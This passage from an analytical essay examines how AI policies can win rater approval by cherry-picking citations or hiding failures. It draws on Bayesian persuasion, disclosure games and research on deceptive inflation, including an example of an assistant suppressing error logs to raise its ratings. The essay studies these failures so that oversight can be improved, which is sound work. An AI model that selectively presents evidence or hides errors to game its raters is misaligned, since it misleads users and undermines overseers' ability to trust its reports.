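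- **Questions and sources.** SciArena gave both competing models the same passages from the scientific literature, in a standard format. Search Arena's systems searched the open web for answers to all kinds of requests, and their irrelevant citations often led to pages on related subjects, which are harder to spot.
- **Categories.** SciArena combined irrelevant and contradicting citations. If its raters mainly penalised contradictions, their response to merely irrelevant citations could be closer to the public's.

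These studies did not measure whether voters opened the sources, so they can't be used to estimate how often voters check. They also don't show whether the winning answers had better verified support, or whether changing the citations would have changed the votes. The researchers' preference for supporting citations is encouraging, but a coefficient of 0.155 raises an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 54%. A reward model trained on their votes would receive a fairly weak signal in favour of supporting citations, and no direct signal about studies that an answer left out.

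### AI judges without access to sources

Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, none of which could open the sources. Skywork's developers had trained it specifically to judge answers. On the SciArena questions, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. Skywork penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points and Llama by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

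Three of the judges also favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, although the researchers had no clear preference about length on these questions. On ResearchQA, the researchers penalised mismatched citations by about 10 points per standard deviation. None of the judges came close to that penalty, even though finding a mismatch requires only the text of the answer.

Hou and colleagues inserted wrong publication years into reference lists, some in the past and others in the future. A future year is easier to recognise as wrong without opening the source, but every judge penalised the incorrect past years more, by 3 to 9 points. The judges evidently respond to details in a reference list, but not in proportion to how clearly those details reveal an error.

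*SciArena* also tested how well AI judges predict researchers' votes from the text of the answers. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a judge that predicted every vote would also reproduce the approvals that raters gave without checking. A judge can correct those approvals only if it can open the sources.

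## What raters infer from evidence they are not shown

A rater who never opens a source can still ask how the policy chose the passages it shows. Three favourable studies are strong evidence if no others exist, but weak evidence if the policy searched through twenty to find them. The approval a policy can gain by cherry-picking therefore depends on what raters assume about the studies it left out.

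### Three favourable studies out of twenty

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each study independently supports the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The policy shows the rater three studies, all favourable.

A face-value rater treats the three studies as a random sample. Each one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, so the odds become

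(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

or a probability of about 93%.

Now suppose the rater knows that the policy had twenty studies, had room for three, and picked favourable ones wherever it could. The three studies now tell the rater only that at least three of the twenty were favourable. This is almost certain if the claim is true. If the claim is false, it still happens 96.5% of the time, because about six of the twenty will favour the claim by chance. The probability that the claim is true is therefore

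1 / (1 + 0.965) ≈ 51%

A rater who takes the evidence at face value will see three favourable studies for nearly every claim, true or false, so they will be 93% sure each time but right only about half the time.

A checker who read all twenty studies would do much better. A typical false claim has six favourable studies and fourteen unfavourable ones, which put its probability at about 0.1%. A typical true claim has the reverse, which puts its probability at 99.9%. The face-value rater overrates the typical false claim by 93 percentage points and underrates the typical true one by 7. The rater who allows for selection overrates the false claim by 51 points and underrates the true one by 49. This rater can barely tell true claims from false ones, but the errors roughly cancel, so apparent support does not exceed verified support on average.

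However, the policy still cherry-picks when the rater allows for selection. If the policy showed two favourable studies and one unfavourable one, this rater would conclude that it had found only two favourable studies among the twenty, and that the claim was almost certainly false. The rater would give more approval to three favourable studies, so training would continue to reward the policy for showing them, even though they no longer mislead the rater.

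### A theorem about raters with a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a more general form of this problem. In its model, the policy sees its whole environment, but the rater sees only certain observations, such as a log file. The rater uses these to form a belief about what happened, then scores the policy's conduct by its expected value under that belief. These scores predict the rater's choices between cases in the same way as the scores from WebGPT's reward model.

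J is the true average value of what a policy does, and J_obs is the average score the rater gives it. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary training on human feedback then favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs.

Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's conduct, counting zero whenever the rater does not overestimate it, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimates. For any policy,

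J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference policy. The rater overestimates the policy more, and the policy scores better.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ and J are both lower. The rater underestimates the policy less, but the policy gives up real value to make a good impression.

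Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

The theorem compares a policy that is truly best with a policy that the rater scores highest, where neither is best by the other's standard. If the observations are deterministic, the highest-scoring policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The highest-scoring policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, it must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification because J is also lower.

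In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program, CUDA. Success brings the total to 11 points and failure brings it to −4. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If it does this and the installation fails, the total is −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The log then contains no message about CUDA, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

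Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The rater scores the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Policy | True value if it fails | Rater's score if it fails | True average (J) | Average score (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

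Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding an error earns a higher rating as long as the silent log scores above −4. This happens when the rater believes the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the user's extra dislike of a hidden failure. Here r is 1 point, so the threshold is about 83%.

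More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure scores it at −4.4. The same rater scores fully logged attempts correctly, at an average of −2.5. Training therefore favours the attempt. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up 3.5 points of real value to prove that it is not hiding anything.

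For cited answers, the environment includes all twenty studies, but the rater sees only the answer and the three studies shown with it. Verified support corresponds to true value, and apparent support to the rater's score. If a policy showed three studies at random, a rater who took the evidence at face value would have an average confidence of 50% in its claims. If the policy picked favourable studies, that average would rise to about 92% and the rater would overestimate false claims much more, so the policy would meet the definition of deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification might be a long list of citations after a simple fact, added because a wary rater marks down short answers.

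The theorem does not establish how large these failures are or how often the two kinds of best policy differ. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality, which shows that a worse policy can be rated above a better one only if the rater's errors favour it by at least the difference in their true value. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors lowers the true value by 0.5 points, and the rater's error favours it by 1.5.

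Lang and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears, with J_obs equal to J, if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly. If the assistant always hid errors, this rater would read every silent log as a failure, and the policy's average score would fall from 4.5 to 3, below the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues call such knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the rater would have to relearn how it behaves after every round.

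### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for mistaken beliefs without asking raters to change. Suppose a rater approves of three cherry-picked studies because they believe the studies are a fair sample. The rater means to approve a well-supported claim, so a learning system that accounted for the mistaken belief could reward good support rather than the three studies.

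Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs the system knew exactly. In three of four cases, the system found the truly best policy where ordinary training did not, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the system could not infer from the ratings how much the rater valued each kind of success separately. When ratings are ambiguous in this way, a system can still learn to hide errors even if it has a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

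Because real raters do not hold beliefs about every step a policy takes, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of broader features, such as whether a robotic hand grasped a ball. The rater's score is the sum of the features the rater thinks are present, each weighted by how much the rater values it. If the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to separate the features, the system can work out the rater's true values. Lang and Forré also prove that an inexact model can be good enough if it can represent everything the exact one can. They suggest building such models from large general-purpose AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

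Li and colleagues object that developers must specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that a specification made for one task does not transfer to open-ended ones. They instead train a second model to read the complete record of the policy's actions and report any deception, which reduces the need to guess what a rater with a partial view believes.

### Raters who assume the worst

In Lang and colleagues' main model, the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. Economists have studied cases where the recipient of evidence considers why the sender, who chooses what to show, has left something out. Under some conditions, this reasoning by the recipient is enough to make the sender reveal everything.

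Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may write the number on it or leave it blank, but may not lie. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers at first assume that a blank box contains the average, 50 apples. The process then goes as follows:

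1. Any seller whose box holds more than 50 apples gains by labelling it.
2. Only boxes with 0 to 50 apples stay blank, so buyers lower their estimate for a blank box to 25.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by labelling theirs, and the estimate falls to 12.5.
4. The same reasoning continues until buyers assume that a blank box is empty.

Vague labels fail to hide the quantity for the same reason. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" can infer exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman shows that this inference holds even when there is only one seller and the buyer will never return, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

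*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, who may withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always show everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so the average estimate after the salesman's reports must equal the average estimate after full data. Since the estimate after a report is never the lower of the two, they must be equal in every case, and the salesman cannot hide anything that matters to the buyer.

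For the twenty studies, this reasoning gives a very different answer from both 93% and 51%. Suppose the rater knows there are twenty studies and lets the policy show any number of them. If the policy shows three favourable studies and no others, the rater assumes the other seventeen are unfavourable. The odds against the claim are then (0.7/0.3)¹⁴, or about 140,000 to 1.

A policy with twelve favourable studies out of twenty does best by showing all twelve. The rater counts the missing eight as unfavourable and arrives at 97%, the same as after reading all twenty. The policy can learn to show every favourable study without reasoning about the rater, because training penalizes it for leaving one out and doesn't reward it for hiding unfavourable ones.

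These results require strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, statements are true, they cost nothing to make or verify, and the buyer knows that the seller knows the facts. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". GopherCite's quotations must match their sources, but the rater cannot learn from that rule what else the policy found.

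### When the rater does not know what evidence exists

If the seller might not know how many apples are in the box, a blank label no longer proves that the box is empty. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information about their firms even when releasing it would not harm the business. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) credit Dye's paper with starting a line of research on receivers who do not know how much evidence the sender has.

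Take a question on which there is a 50% chance that no study exists and a 50% chance that the policy finds exactly one. As before, the study favours a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, and the prior odds are even. If the policy shows an unfavourable study, the rater's belief in the claim falls to 30%. If it shows nothing, the rater has to consider that there may have been nothing to show:

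0.65 / (0.65 + 0.85) ≈ 43%

Here 0.65 is the chance that the policy shows nothing when the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), and 0.85 is the chance when it is false. The policy gains 13 points by hiding the unfavourable study, even though the rater knows it might. When there was no study, the rater's suspicion lowers belief in the claim from 50% to 43%, even though the policy hid nothing.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern for a sender who may have good evidence, bad evidence or none. In the only equilibrium, the sender shows good evidence when they have it and otherwise shows none.

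Uncertainty about the size of the pool has a similar effect. Suppose the rater sees three favourable studies and thinks it equally likely that the policy had only those three or picked them from twenty. The rater then puts the probability that the claim is true at about 58%. This is too high if the policy picked from twenty (51% would be correct) and far too low if it had only three (93%). A rater who allows for selection this way is right on average but still favours policies that searched widely over those that found little and showed all of it.

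In a model by Dai and colleagues, a sender can run extra experiments in private and disclose only the results that help. If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments the sender could have run, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by disclosing that many results, even if some are uninformative. The receiver has reason to suspect hidden results only when the maximum is unknown.

A dishonest policy can show some unfavourable evidence, so a rater cannot treat this as a reliable sign of honesty. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender does nearly as well as possible by claiming that things are better than they are and then selecting a large body of data that looks typical of that claim. Suppose six of twenty studies support a false claim, and a rater expects about 70% of studies to support a true one. The policy could show the six favourable studies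 with three of the fourteen unfavourable ones. Two thirds of the studies shown would then support the claim, which is close to the expected 70%, and the three unfavourable studies would make the selection look fair.

A rater with some idea of how widely the policy searched can still discount its evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) works through a case in which a sender runs an unknown number of identical experiments and shows only the best result. If the sender runs two on average, a good result that would justify 83% confidence if it came from a single experiment justifies only 75%. The sender can design the experiment with this discount in mind. This is a problem in Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how to choose evidence for a rational audience.

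### When only a few items fit

If twenty studies exist and the answer has room for only three, a rater's scepticism about missing studies cannot force the policy to disclose them all, even if the rater knows the total. Any answer must omit seventeen, so the rather has no reason to mark the policy down for omitting them.

Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If studies varied in strength, a rater shown the best three of twenty could infer that the other seventeen were no more favourable than the third. But in the opening example studies are only favourable or unfavourable, so three favourable ones set no upper limit on the rest, and the rater stays near 51%.

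In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) ask how much freedom to give a sender who can disclose some but not all of the evidence. They find that restricting the sender's choice can make the disclosures more informative.

Suppose a rater has to judge whether the claim is true after seeing three of the twenty studies. If the policy may choose which three to show, the rater will be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If the three must be drawn at random, the rater sees the same amount of evidence but can go with the majority and be right 78% of the time.

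A developer could apply such a rule in software, for example by having a separate program select the three largest trials from the policy's search results. This would help only if the rule also covered the search, because a policy that controls the search terms can bias the results before the program selects from them.

### Which raters the argument needs

The argument depends on raters allowing too little for selection, though they needn't ignore it completely. A generally sceptical rater who believes that the policy picked its three favourable studies from five, when it really picked them from twenty, will be 84% confident when they should be 51% confident.

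Experience can lead reasonable raters into this position, just as a run of sound answers can lead them to stop checking. Three favourable studies justify close to 93% confidence when the policy shows whichever studies it finds first, but only 51% once training has taught it to search for favourable ones. A reward model has the same problem because it reproduces the allowance raters made for an earlier version of the policy.

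Researchers have not directly measured how much raters allow for selection when they judge cited answers, but the available evidence suggests that they often allow too little. GopherCite's raters did not know how many passages the policy had to choose from, so even a careful rater would have had to guess how much to discount the evidence. The public voters in *Search Arena* favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so they are unlikely to have been thinking about evidence that was left out. Some economists study receivers who take what they see at face value. The receiver in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), for example, averages the evidence on display.

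Training would favour full disclosure if raters knew the size of the evidence pool, let the policy show any number of studies, and counted every missing study as unfavourable. This part of the argument would then fail. If the policy could show only three studies, knowing the pool's size would protect raters from false confidence, but they could not tell most true claims from false ones without examining the pool themselves or having someone else do it.

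## Bayesian persuasion of a rater who can pay to check

Raters can discount evidence that looks selected, and they can also spend effort checking it. Bayesian persuasion can model both responses together. In its standard form, the audience knows the sender's rule for choosing evidence, and the theory gives an upper limit on the approval a policy can win from such an audience. Checks that take little effort lower that limit, even if raters rarely do them.

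### The best rule when raters cannot check

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Even so, the prosecutor can design it so that the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

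The same numbers apply to a policy and a rater. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are sound, meaning that they have verified support. The rater approves an answer if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without evidence, the rater rejects everything. If the evidence always revealed which answers were sound, the rater would approve 30.

The policy gets more approval by showing strong-looking evidence for all 30 sound answers and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and weak evidence for the other 40. The rater knows the policy does this, so after seeing strong-looking evidence, the rater is exactly 50% confident that the answer is sound. The rater approves all 60 answers that come with such evidence, and half of them are unsound.

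No rule can win more than 60 approvals. A rational rater's confidence must average 30% across all the answers, so it can't reach 50% for more than 60 of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would get the sender a better result from a rational receiver, so the limit applies even to a policy that does not commit to a rule.

The rater gains nothing from the evidence. They judge 70 answers correctly, the same number as if they had rejected every answer.

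For more complicated cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph. Let v(μ) be the chance of approval when the rater's confidence is μ. A rule for showing evidence spreads the rater's confidence over several levels, and the average of those levels has to equal the starting confidence, μ₀. Any spread with the right average is possible. The most approval the policy can win is therefore

V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ)·v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ)·μ = μ₀

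where τ(μ) is the share of answers that leave the rater at confidence μ. On the graph, V is the concave envelope of v, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. In the example, v is 0 below 50% confidence and 1 from there upwards. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at zero confidence to 1 at 50% confidence, and its height at 30% is 0.6.

The policy gains because the verdict jumps from rejection to approval at a single level of confidence. If the rater instead gave each answer a score equal to their confidence, v would be a straight line and the average score would be 30% under every rule. Collecting graded scores would remove this particular advantage, provided raters know the rule and report their confidence accurately.

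### What the option to check changes

Suppose the rater can buy a check that always reveals whether an answer is sound. Let a correct verdict be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let c be the cost of the check on the same scale. In the earlier example, a check cost $1 and a wrong verdict cost $2, so c was 0.5.

A rater with confidence μ in an answer is right with probability μ if they approve it without checking and 1 − μ if they reject it. A rater who checks is always right, but checking lowers their payoff from 1 to 1 − c. If c is below 0.5, the rater therefore rejects when μ is below c, checks when it is between c and 1 − c, and approves without checking only when it is at least 1 − c.

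An unsound answer can now win approval only if the rater does not check it. The policy does best by showing strong evidence for every sound answer and for just enough unsound ones to leave the rater's confidence at exactly 1 − c. Sound answers are 0.3 of the total and make up a share 1 − c of the approvals, so

approval = 0.3 / (1 − c)

and the unsound share of approvals is c.

With c = 0.1, strong evidence has to leave the rater 90% confident. The rater approves 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of the answers, and one in ten approved answers is unsound. With c = 0.3, the rater approves 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and three in ten approved answers are unsound. The table also gives the false approval rate, which is the share of unsound answers that the rater approves.

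| Cost of a check (c) | Confidence needed to approve unchecked | Answers approved | Unsound share of approvals | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60% | 50% | 43% |

For any c up to 0.5, at most a share c of unchecked approvals can be unsound, because a rater who knew the share was higher would check or reject. This limit does not depend on how many answers are sound to begin with, but the actual share can be lower. If 98% of answers were sound and c were 0.1, the rater would approve everything unchecked, and only 2% of approvals would be unsound.

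In this model, the rater never checks but can still hold unsound approvals to 10%, because less reliable evidence would make the rater start checking. The approval formula with q = 0, by contrast, would leave the policy free to optimize appearance alone. Low rates of checking, such as the 9.8% that Ding and colleagues measured, therefore don't establish that people are easy to mislead, since people might check more if the evidence got worse.

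### When cheaper checks backfire

A real check rarely gives complete certainty for a fixed price. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) let the receiver buy as much extra information as they like, at a cost that grows with the expected reduction in their uncertainty. Matysková and Montes prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver buys none, because the sender can first reveal, at no cost, whatever the receiver would have found out, without changing the final decisions.

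The results resemble those for the simple check. An earlier paper with the same title, Matysková (2018), works out the thresholds for a buyer whose gains and losses match the rater's. If λ is the price of information, the receiver accepts without further research at a confidence of

e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

or more. This is 88% when λ is 0.5 and 73% when λ is 1. With 30% of answers sound, the policy could win approval for 34% and 41% of them respectively.

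Matysková and Montes find that lowering the receiver's cost of information never helps the sender. With two possible truths and two possible decisions, it generally leaves the receiver at least as well off. With more decisions, it can hurt the receiver too. Matysková gives an example in which the receiver has a safe option as well as two risky ones, much as a rater might be able to mark an answer "partly supported". The receiver starts out 10% confident. If the receiver cannot do any research, the sender's best rule raises that confidence to 47% when the news is good, which is enough for the receiver to choose the risky option that the sender wants. If the receiver can do research at a moderate cost, the sender would have to provide too much information to make that option worth pursuing. The sender settles for the safe option, and good news raises the receiver's confidence only to 28%.

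Unreliable checks cause a different problem. Matysková also considers a check with a fixed price that gives the right result with probability p. Suppose p is 0.8 and the check costs 0.05. The rater then checks at any confidence from 25% up to 75%. The rule that wins the most approval now makes the rater check often:

- For 90% of answers, the evidence leaves the rater 25% confident and only just willing to check. The check comes back favourable for 35% of these answers.
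- For the other 10%, the evidence leaves the rater 75% confident, and the rater approves without checking.

In total, the rater approves 41.5% of the answers, and 39% of those approvals are unsound. With a perfect check at the same price, 5% of approvals would have been unsound.

The rater would be better off if the same unreliable check cost 0.1 instead of 0.05. The policy would then win more approval by avoiding checks, which would require leaving the rater 70% confident. The rater would be right 87% of the time and have no checking costs. When the check costs 0.05, the value of the rater's correct verdicts minus the cost of checking is only 75%.

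A receiver might therefore choose a worse test on purpose. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) studies certifiers who combine applicants' disclosures with their own tests. Applicants may disclose less when the certifier cannot commit in advance to how much it will test, and the certifier may then prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate test. Developers can make such commitments in rating instructions, for example by requiring raters to fully check a fixed share of answers.

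### When reading the evidence is costly

A rater spends some effort reading what the policy shows before any search for independent evidence. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) analyse a receiver who must spend effort to take in the sender's message. A sender who shares the receiver's goals keeps messages simple to help the receiver avoid mistakes, while one with different goals uses detailed messages to exploit the receiver's inattention. The long citation lists that AI search products attach to their answers would fit the second pattern, but also a sincere attempt to be thorough.

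Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei studied the case where both sides want the same decision but the sender gives no weight to the receiver's effort. They found that showing everything is best when the decision involves a single issue. When it involves several, a well-meaning sender may leave out some accurate information so that the receiver pays attention to the rest, so an omission does not always indicate cherry-picking. According to Matysková and Montes, Wei later extended the model to parties who disagree, and found that a receiver who needs very little effort to read can end up worse off. Such a receiver reads almost anything, so the sender has little need to make the information useful.

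*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) treats attention as the chance that the receiver takes in the evidence, so the sender has to make the evidence worth reading as well as favourable. In the paper's applications, the sender does best by revealing the truth about poor cases and grouping the better ones together. A policy that followed this strategy would reveal which of its answers were weakest and make the mediocre ones hard to distinguish from the excellent ones.

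### When raters can check only one source

A rater with time to open only one source has to decide which one. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener who can verify only one of two facts behind a speaker's request. They looked for the rule for what to check and when to accept that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

Suppose an answer cites two sources, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval only if both are good. If the rater opens only the source the policy suggests, the policy can suggest a good one whenever there is one. The rater then wrongly approves every answer with exactly one good source, which is half of all answers. If the rater instead opens one source at random, the rater rejects half of those answers, and a quarter of all verdicts are wrong.

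No rule can reduce the errors below a quarter. The policy can present an answer with one good source exactly as it would present an answer with two, and the rater will approve the weaker answer whenever they open its good source. So any rule that lets through fewer answers with a bad second source must let through more with a bad first source or reject more answers that deserve approval.

If one good source were enough to justify approval, the policy should instead choose which source the rater checks, because it can always point to the good one. A rater choosing at random would wrongly reject half of the answers that have only one good source.

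Receivers sometimes gain nothing by committing to a rule in advance, and Arieli and Stewart trace research on when this happens back to Glazer and Rubinstein. It happens in the example with two required sources, because a rater who opens a random source and finds it good is exactly 50% confident that both are good, and so has no reason to abandon the rule. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) study a related model and find that the receiver's best test is partly random. A predictable test would be more informative in itself, but the random one gives the sender a better incentive to disclose.

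### Does a trained policy commit to a rule?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender cannot change the rule after seeing the result. They justify this assumption with cases such as a school that adopts a coarse grading scheme, or a drug company that must register a trial before running it. A trained policy is similar in that its parameters are fixed once a round of training ends, and they determine how often it shows strong-looking evidence for each kind of question.

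Raters fit the theory less well because they do not know the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender has to consider that a more misleading rule will make the receiver more suspicious. In training, such suspicion affects the policy only if raters notice that the rule has become more misleading and their new judgments are used to update the policy.

Suppose checks cost 0.1 and raters are used to the best rule for that cost, under which strong evidence justifies 90% confidence. Training then leads the policy to show strong evidence for every answer. Raters who still expect the old rule approve everything without checking, and 70% of their approvals are unsound. If they knew the new rule, strong evidence would leave them only 30% confident, so they would check every answer and approve only the sound ones. The option to check therefore protects raters only if they learn that the rule has changed.

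Raters could learn this without opening a source, because strong evidence used to accompany one answer in three and now accompanies all of them. A developer can similarly calculate that if an audit finds 30% of answers are sound and raters approve 60%, at least half of the approvals must be wrong.

An observer can learn much less from the approval rate alone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors persuaded the court as effectively as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. But if everyone convicted was guilty and the court was almost 50% sure of guilt in every acquittal, close to 70% of all defendants were guilty.

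A policy might also follow a known rule only some of the time. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report is sometimes the official one and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and readers cannot tell which. Suppose raters likewise know that a policy does not follow its rule for some of its answers and shows strong evidence for all of those. If this share is at most 3/7, or about 43%, a stricter rule for the other answers can keep total approval at 60%. Above that share, strong evidence always leaves raters less than 50% confident, and raters who cannot check reject everything.

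A policy that selects from genuine evidence may not need to commit to a public rule. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who experiments in private and discloses selectively can do as well as one who does commit. This holds, for example, if the sender only wants approval and can always run at least one experiment. Suppose a test always favours sound answers and favours unsound ones 27% of the time. The policy runs it, and after each run has a 50% chance of being able to run it again. If the policy shows raters only the best result, that result will be favourable for 43% of unsound answers. Raters who correctly account for this selection will still approve 60% of all answers, the same share as under the best public rule.

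### Language models as senders and receivers

Researchers have begun to use language models as both sender and receiver. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned collections of human debates into games in which one model tries to move another towards a given position, and rewarded the sender for how far the receiver moved. With reinforcement learning, even a model with 3 billion parameters achieved gains comparable to those of much larger models, and some of the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

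Training kept the receiver's parameters fixed, so the receiver could not learn to distrust a sender that had become more selective. In this respect, the experiment is closer to training against a fixed reward model than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. The reward also did not depend on whether the receiver's new position was correct.

Real receivers may also reason imperfectly about a rule they know. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to act as a court judging evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. They told the models to revise their beliefs using different mathematical rules, some rational and some biased. Large models could follow the rules approximately, but small ones struggled without further training.

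One of these rules, Grether's α-β model, can represent people who give too little weight to how common something is. It raises the starting odds to the power α, which is 1 for a rational person. In the original rating example, the starting odds that an answer is sound are 3 to 7. A rater with an α of 0.5 treats them as about 2 to 3. The policy can then show strong evidence for 65% of unsound answers, up from 43%, and still win approval. This rater approves 76% of all answers despite knowing exactly how the policy selects its evidence, and 60% of those approvals are unsound.

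## Stronger optimization and larger evidence pools

Raters' errors may cancel out over a random set of answers, but selection favours the answers that raters overrate. The size of this regressional effect depends on how many answers the system chooses from and how large the errors are.

### The best of 64 answers

Let an answer's score be V + S, where V is the verified support its evidence provides and S is its persuasive surplus, the amount by which raters overrate that evidence. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero. V has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the scale, and S has a standard deviation of σ.

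Take σ = 2 and let V and S be independent. The score then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean on average, so best-of-64 raises the score by about 5.24 points. V and S share this gain in proportion to their variances, 1 and 4:

gain in V ≈ 5.24 × 1/5 ≈ 1.05

gain in S ≈ 5.24 × 4/5 ≈ 4.2

The raters' errors averaged zero before selection, but after it they overrate the typical selected answer by 4.2 points. Verified support has also risen by about one point, so the weak conclusion holds but the strong one does not.

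Verified support can fall if V and S conflict, for example because careful evidence is full of caveats that put raters off. Let ρ be the correlation between V and S, and let m be the expected maximum, which is 2.34 for 64 samples. Then

gain in V = m × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

The square root is positive, so V falls only if 1 + ρσ is negative. With σ = 2, this requires a correlation below −0.5. At ρ = −0.6, for example, best-of-64 lowers V by 0.29 points. If σ is 1 or less, V cannot fall, because no correlation is lower than −1.

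| Samples | Gain in V (ρ = 0) | Gain in S (ρ = 0) | Gain in V (ρ = −0.6) | Gain in S (ρ = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 | −0.13 | 1.79 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 3.16 | −0.22 | 3.07 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 4.19 | −0.29 | 4.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 | −0.40 | 5.63 |

The total score rises in both cases, but each extra sample adds less than the one before. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of n normal draws never exceeds √(2 ln n). Going from 64 samples to 1,000 increases each effect by only 38%.

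*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) expresses the same relationship by writing the gain in quality as m times the correlation between the score and true quality. In the example, the correlation is 0.45 when V and S are independent and −0.12 when ρ is −0.6. Under these assumptions, selection lowers verified support only if the higher-scoring answers had worse support before selection. A developer could test for this by having experts check a random sample of the starting policy's answers.

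Optimization can waste a lot of computation even when the correlation is positive. At a correlation of 0.45, the policy needs about 57 samples to reach the verified support that it would reach with four samples and a perfect checker.

### When support rises and then falls

With normal distributions, more selection moves verified support in one direction only. Many experiments instead find that true quality rises and then falls.

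Rare but very persuasive answers can produce this pattern. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a feature, such as a famous scientist's name, that always wins raters over but is unrelated to the quality of the evidence, and that raters judge all other answers accurately. A set of 16 samples usually contains no such answer, and selection raises V by 1.51 points on average. A set of 64 contains at least one 47% of the time, and the average gain falls to 1.32 points. A set of 256 almost always contains one, and the average gain is only 0.83 points.

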